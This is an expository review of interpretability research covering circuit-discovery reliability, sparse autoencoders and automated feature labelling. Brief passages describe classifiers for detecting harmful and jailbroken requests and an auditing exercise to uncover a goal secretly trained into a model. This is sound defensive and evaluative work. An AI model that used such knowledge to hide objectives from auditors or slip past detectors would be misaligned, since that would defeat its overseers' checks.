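The team first made circuits without any search, by taking each task's published or known circuit and swapping between one component and 75% of its components for others, keeping the size the same. With replacement values from other prompts, the misranking rate for pairs of edited circuits was 4.4% to 7.8% on the four pretrained-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the ten InterpBench models. Because no search was involved, these errors must come from the evaluation.

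They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits from the same method. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges. The table gives the misranking rate on the four pretrained-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the wrong circuit.

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
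| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The first column is the fairest test because $Q$ also used values from other prompts. The other two columns partly repeat the earlier finding that circuits score differently under different ablations.

The losses in the first column are small. Each circuit processed the 100 test prompts three times with different replacement values, so a loss of one point equals three wrong answers in 300 runs. Some of these misrankings may be due to chance. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because $F$ compares all output probabilities while $Q$ depends only on the answer. However, using a logit or probability difference for $F$ gave similar rates, so the KL divergence is not the only cause.

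Geng and colleagues propose that the ablation itself causes many of the errors, an effect they call context distortion. Suppose a neuron in the circuit turns on when its input exceeds 4. In the intact model, it receives 2 from inside the circuit and 3 from outside, so it turns on. If the ablation cuts the outside contribution to 1, the total is 3 and the neuron stays off, so the circuit fails even though it includes the right neuron. A circuit that the model relies on less could score better because its parts are less sensitive to the change.

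To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the two circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the order on one set of prompts and also on the other. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the affected nodes' outside inputs, typically the inputs to a single node.

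This is good evidence that context distortion can cause misranking, but it doesn't show how much of all misranking it causes. The team tried up to 50 restorations per case, and the restored signals may have given a circuit information it could not compute itself. $Q$, the measure of which circuit is better, also comes from circuits whose surroundings the team had ablated, so context distortion can affect it too. The team acknowledges that the study identifies circuits that match the model's answers less well, and that these may not be the ones that misdescribe its mechanism.

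### Changing the wording and changing the task

Faithfulness on one set of prompts also doesn't show that a circuit applies to other prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, completing repeated sequences and remembering which object is in which box. The variants changed the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 5% of edges, and then tested each circuit on related variants.

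In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The team counted a failure when a circuit's faithfulness on the other variant was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling error, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the object in the first box mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box.

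The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the same task, because a failure in only one direction could also mean that one circuit contains the other plus extra parts. No pair of addition or sequence variants failed in both directions, so the model does not always use a different mechanism when the wording changes.

A search can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit without the faithfulness score showing it. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues ran one search on a mix of both tasks' prompts, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 15% of its edges appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both.

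The team proposes grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching, so that each group gets its own circuit. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this mostly put the variants into different groups, and in four of the pairs the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced such a split in two of the seven. On the other pairs, the method did not consistently outperform random grouping, so it is more useful for suggesting differences than for confirming them.

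Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit belongs to its task at all. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of nodes, and then defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They measured two properties:

- **Consistency** is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
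- **Specificity** is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, the median consistency was 88.6%, but the specificity was only 0.7 percentage points, meaning that ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. When the nodes were individual MLP neurons, consistency fell to 3.9% and specificity rose to 29.4 points. The same pattern appeared with RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

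The larger circuits overlap mainly because they contain the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits had 17 nodes in common, and 14 of them were MLPs. An MLP contains thousands of neurons that may serve different purposes, so ablating a whole MLP is likely to damage many tasks. Li and Subramani also compared only the circuits' nodes, so their test would not distinguish two tasks that use the same nodes through different connections.

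The choice of method affected which nodes a circuit contained more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined nodes on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Uses for a circuit that is not unique

Some researchers reply that a circuit can be useful even if others would fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model. In the dispute over patching along a direction, Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds. Chen and colleagues also consider the circuits they found meaningful, but describe each as one of many ways the model can perform the task.

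Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison works less well for circuits with few edges in common, because they can give all the same answers and still imply different results for removing a particular head. A researcher can find out which result is right by removing that head from the full model.

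The pragmatic defence justifies using a circuit to predict the model's behaviour on prompts like those used to test the circuit. Rai and colleagues show that even a small change to the task can produce prompts too different for the defence to apply, so researchers should test the circuit on new variants of the task before relying on it.

It also covers control, provided that changing the circuit has the intended effect and does little damage elsewhere. Faithfulness measures neither the effect nor the damage, but Li and Subramani's specificity test measures damage to other tasks. The circuits made of heads and MLPs mostly failed this test. The neuron circuits did better, except on the indirect-object task, where ablating the circuit left accuracy unchanged.

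The defence does not cover the claim that a model performs a task only in the way the circuit describes. Removing a circuit for an unwanted behaviour may not eliminate the behaviour, because the model may also produce it through other parts. The defence also does not cover the claim that two models work differently because their circuits share few edges, since two searches for the same behaviour in the same model can find circuits that share fewer than 5% of their edges.

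## Features learned by sparse autoencoders, from 2023

Finding a circuit's connections does not explain what its nodes represent, and single neurons often have no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From 2023, many researchers stopped treating neurons as the unit of explanation and instead used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in activation space that each have one meaning.

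### When it pays to share neurons

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show when a network benefits from superposition. A matrix $W$ compresses a list of feature values, $x$, into fewer dimensions, and the network then tries to recover the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. With three features and only two dimensions, the network could give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

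$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $b$ is zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 2, the compressed vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the compressed vector is about (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers only 0.5 for each. If all three have a value of 1, the directions cancel, so the compressed vector is (0, 0) and the network outputs 0 for every feature.

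Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues saw this change in a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out the interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial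 phase, in which features overlap but the network still drops some of them, from a full phase, in which it represents them all.

Neurons can also have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on–off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model's average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Their attempts to train models without superposition did not produce neurons with clear meanings, so they turned to extracting features from ordinary models. Other researchers have since argued that superposition was the wrong explanation and have returned to studying neurons.

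### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the compression. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, and its encoder computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions, $d_i$, plus a fixed vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

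Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two terms. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without making the features any sparser.

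If training has found the three directions above, the strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both reconstruct the earlier activation (2, 0) perfectly, because the directions add up to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

The penalty also biases the strengths downwards. With only the first feature active, the loss is $(2 - f_1)^2 + 0.1 f_1$, which is smallest at 1.95 instead of 2. Two later designs avoid this:

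- **TopK** keeps the $k$ highest encoder values for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty on strength, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the highest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature a learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it stay as they are. With a threshold of 0.3, encoder values of 0.2 and 2 become 0 and 2. An ordinary ReLU could also remove the 0.2 by subtracting 0.3 from everything, but it would then reduce the 2 to 1.7. Training usually penalises the number of active features, not their total strength.

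Researchers call the autoencoder's hidden units "features", but the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so these units need not match properties that the model uses.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

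One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature raises the scores of Arabic tokens in the output, and fixing it at a high value made the model write Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature's.

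Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. They advise caution with these figures because each further gain may need many more features, and not every feature is interpretable.

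*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) applied the method to small open models with several layers. On the indirect-object task, the features it found located the cause of the model's answer more precisely than earlier ways of splitting up activations.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. "Dead" features, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest.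 The largest therefore had about 12 million live features.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in code responds to a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. Raising it made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

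These demonstrations show that the directions affect the output in ways that fit their labels. They are weaker evidence about the features' normal role, because the team set the features to positive or negative values three to ten times their usual maximum. The team also tested the addition feature at normal strength, on a prompt that required the model to run an addition function, and found it among the ten features with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

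The labels can mislead too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate feature's name describes only its strongest activations, and that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weak activations are less specific, but they consider strong activations more important because these have the largest effect on the model.

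OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024) reported a TopK dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. At 128 active features per token, TopK reconstructions harmed GPT-4's predictions less than reconstructions from other designs with the same reconstruction error. However, replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the largest dictionary made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

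### Splitting, absorption and missing features

Larger dictionaries add new features and also divide existing ones. A feature for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. One of the three responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, so splitting can reveal a real distinction. But splitting also makes the number of features depend partly on the dictionary size a researcher chooses.

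David Chanin and colleagues identified a fault called absorption, in which a feature that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate on some of the inputs it should. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". If their directions are perpendicular and of length 1, activating both with a strength of 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. A single direction that combines them adds only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors a "short" feature that also encodes the first letter. The general feature then stays inactive on "short", so anyone using it to detect words beginning with S would miss that word.

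Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss several such faults in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries both contain features that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average number of active features, so it penalizes two features that are each active on 10% of tokens as much as one active on 19% and one active on 1%. Adding a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency removed most of the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse. The team considers absorption more tractable since the introduction of Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries so that the broad features must also reconstruct the input without the narrow ones.

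Dictionaries also leave concepts out. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live features to have that chance. The information may still be present in a combination of features, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. So failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

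Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can also give different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000, trained on Llama 3 8B, were shared between runs. Close matches such as the one for Arabic script are therefore not typical of every dictionary. A feature that appears in one run may be a real property of the model that other runs missed, or it may come from one of many equally good ways to divide up the same activations.

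### Good scores from random parts

If a dictionary's features reflect what a model has learned, a network that has learned nothing should give worse ones. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting dictionary contained many features for single tokens and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary sets of text, which the team could not interpret. Thomas Heap and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that automatic scores rated features from random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones. (Such scores come from a second language model that describes a feature and then uses the description to predict when it is active.)

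Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each vector. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four explained 71% of the variance while recovering mainly the most common directions, so an autoencoder can reconstruct data well using the wrong features.

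They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, keeping some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or close to random values. The table shows results for about 160 active features per token. The reconstruction scores are for JumpReLU autoencoders, and the other scores are for BatchTopK ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept close to random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
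| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "close to random" constraint allows more learning than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features had an interpretability score above 0.7. So training matters, but a freely trained dictionary and a heavily restricted one get similar scores on the benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a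 criticism of the benchmarks, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) found that the scores also depended little on the amount of training data. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Pythia-160M, ten times as much data raised the interpretability score from 0.659 to 0.671 and concept detection accuracy from 0.719 to 0.730. The paper also warns that dictionaries with similar scores may not contain the same features.

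### Comparisons with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues argued that if dictionaries capture a model's concepts, they should already help with some practical task. They chose to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They hypothesized that a classifier using only a few meaningful features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on new kinds of jailbreak.

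They compared such classifiers with ordinary linear probes in Gemma 2 9B. The linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets and jailbreaks. Classifiers that used a single feature did much worse. With about 20 features, they matched the probes on familiar data but did worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

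Part of the problem was that the reconstruction lost information. On new data, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's output scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from bad features and how much from the task. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have helped.

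Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered many more classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focusing on conditions in which autoencoders seemed likely to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Classifiers built on autoencoder features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each task did not consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

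Dictionaries appeared to have an advantage because a researcher can take each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt. A team at Anthropic had found that this worked slightly better than linear probes for detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that dictionaries had no consistent advantage over a probe with its own attention mechanism, which can also combine information from the whole prompt.

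AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tested steering as well as detection in two Gemma 2 models. Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. Autoencoder features were not competitive on either task. Templeton and colleagues' demonstrations are compatible with this result, because they showed only that features can steer a model, not that they steer it better than a prompt does.

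### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Probes need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, also argued that the DeepMind comparison was not a fair test of dictionaries, because even a complete and accurate dictionary might not improve a classifier. The comparison depends on whether rules that use few concepts generalise better, which is a separate question from whether the dictionary is good.

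Marks favours tests in which people use their understanding of the features. In one, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They found and removed the features related to gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. He still thinks the approach could help when no such shortcut exists.

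The DeepMind team did make one useful discovery with its dictionaries, which was that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team noticed this because a feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. It corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, and doing so probably helped the linear probes too. The team doubts it would have noticed the question marks from the probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the ordinary text that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

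Simpler methods have also done well at finding hidden objectives. Marks cites an exercise in which auditors had to discover a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Autoencoder features helped, but searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. That search requires access to the training data, which outside researchers often lack.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority after these results, but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind released open dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and followed them with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing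 its activations. The autoencoders use Matryoshka training to reduce faults in earlier autoencoders. Each autoencoder for a base model has a version for the corresponding chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

A dictionary can be good enough for exploration without being good enough to explain a model fully. Even a feature found in only one training run can lead a researcher to a flaw in a dataset, which the researcher can then confirm by reading the data. The 2026 tests with random parts are not evidence against this use, because they measured reconstruction, automatic interpretability scores, and the detection and editing of concepts chosen in advance.

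## Automatic descriptions of neurons and features, from 2023

A large sparse autoencoder has millions of features identified only by number, far too many for people to label by reading text. GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200 neurons, which pose the same problem. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used language models to write labels for neurons and features and to test those labels.

### What the top passages have in common

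The oldest way to label a unit (a neuron or a feature) is to run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the pattern found can depend on the collection. When they gave BERT questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described an event, such as a band signing a new contract. With sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

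Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. However, they both found one in 27 of 33 sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron or direction to represent the pattern. The researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets.

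### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and a test of each label. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A model reads only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. This is the simulation.
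3. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2. A simulation of 0, 0, 9 and 3 scores 1, because only the relative sizes matter. A simulation of 0, 0, 5 and 5 is active on the right tokens but gives them equal values, so it scores 0.82.

OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, while more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues counted about 1,700 such explanations in the published data, or 0.6%, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Newer models may be easier to label. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

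Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They used a language model to write sentences that fitted each label, and searched a large body of text for other sentences that activated the labelled neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the label.

Labels that are too broad can score well because each score came from only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages will include one only about 0.5% of the time, so the score will almost never reflect the error in the label.

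They also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. If a group of neurons holds the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from the same prompt with 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did much better, so the labels had missed useful neurons. The test required changing hundreds of neurons at a time, and the team found no task on which changing just one altered the answer.

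### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with simpler questions. In **detection**, a model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In **fuzzing**, it reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

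Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its label is just "the word 'bank'". The label will pass the fuzzing test because the feature only ever activates on that word. Detection could expose the mistake with a passage about a bank loan, but few randomly chosen passages mention a bank of any kind. Detection is better at exposing this kind of mistake when the word is common, such as "the", because many passages contain the word without activating the feature.

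EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak check on whether a label is too broad. As a result, the scores favour vague labels. The OpenAI team had already noticed that its explanations tended to be too broad, and Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of them. The label "pizza and related food items", for instance, does not make clear whether pasta is included. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes writing labels in a structured language instead of free text.

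The choice of passages also affects how broad a label is. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the top passages were specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths covered more but could become too general to be useful. The passages were 32 tokens long, so the method is likely to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

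The main advantage of automatic labelling is that researchers can afford to label every feature in a large dictionary, then search the labels for features worth testing. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. Testing the labels of 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $590 by detection or $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. The scores also correlated reasonably well with human ratings of 81 labels, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

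But a feature's score can change a great deal when researchers repeat the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, where a share below 0.5 is poor. When they drew new passages from the same collection of text, the share for detection scores was only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

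Rewording the labels changed detection scores little (0.82 and 0.93), but fuzzing scores depended heavily on the wording (0.24 and 0.27). Average scores were steadier, with the average detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An average can describe a dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't show which labels to trust. Even averages are risky for comparing autoencoder designs, because the design never accounted for more than 11% of the variation in scores.

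### When a label fits the input but not the output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test how well a description predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real feature with this problem. The feature is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, so someone reading its top passages would probably label it "business competition". This label could do well on detection because it picks out the right passages. But when the researchers amplified the feature, the model moved towards the concept of war, so the label would mislead anyone who amplified the feature to make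 the model write about business. The two concepts are connected because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test whether labels describe a feature's effect on the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model write three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. A judge model read the label and tried to pick the set written with the feature amplified, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on the passages that activate the feature most, and 56.5% of the time with labels based on the tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises or lowers most. Labels that combined the two kinds of evidence generally did best on tests of both input and output.

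The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one label was more general than the other, or the two described different aspects of the feature.

Paulo and colleagues use a different output test, called intervention scoring. It measures how much more likely a model rates the feature's label after reading text generated with the feature amplified than after reading ordinary text. They found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation but whose activation follows no simple pattern in the input. Its detection score was 0.6, so a researcher using only detection might have dismissed it as meaningless.

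Output tests also have weaknesses. Steering a feature strongly enough can make the model repeat the same few words, which makes almost any feature easy to label, so researchers have to compare features at the same steering strength. Labels based on output tokens also work poorly for features that words do not express naturally, such as a token's position. A label that accurately describes a feature's effect on the output may not predict when the feature is active.

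### Agents that run their own experiments

In all these methods, a model writes a label from evidence that someone else has selected, whereas an interpretability agent chooses its own experiments and revises its explanation based on the results. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, MAIA, which studies neurons in vision models by generating and editing images. Its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both for trained models and for artificial neurons with known correct descriptions.

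*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applied the idea to autoencoder features in Gemma 2. For each possible label, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then uses the failures to revise the label. One feature was originally labeled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds mainly to informal French.

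Such cases are more convincing than the overall results. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed against up to four revised ones, and with four, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Only the Claude result is above that level, and it covers just 60 features.

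Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built DAFI, an agent that writes separate labels for a feature's input and output and tries to explain how they are connected. Its input test includes near misses, such as passages about financial banks for the river feature. The input score is high only if the feature responds to prompts that fit the label and stays inactive on the near misses. On 100 Gemma 2 features, DAFI scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that describes only the input. DAFI uses these scores to revise its labels, which probably gives it an advantage. The input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of the features that had reliable labels on both sides.

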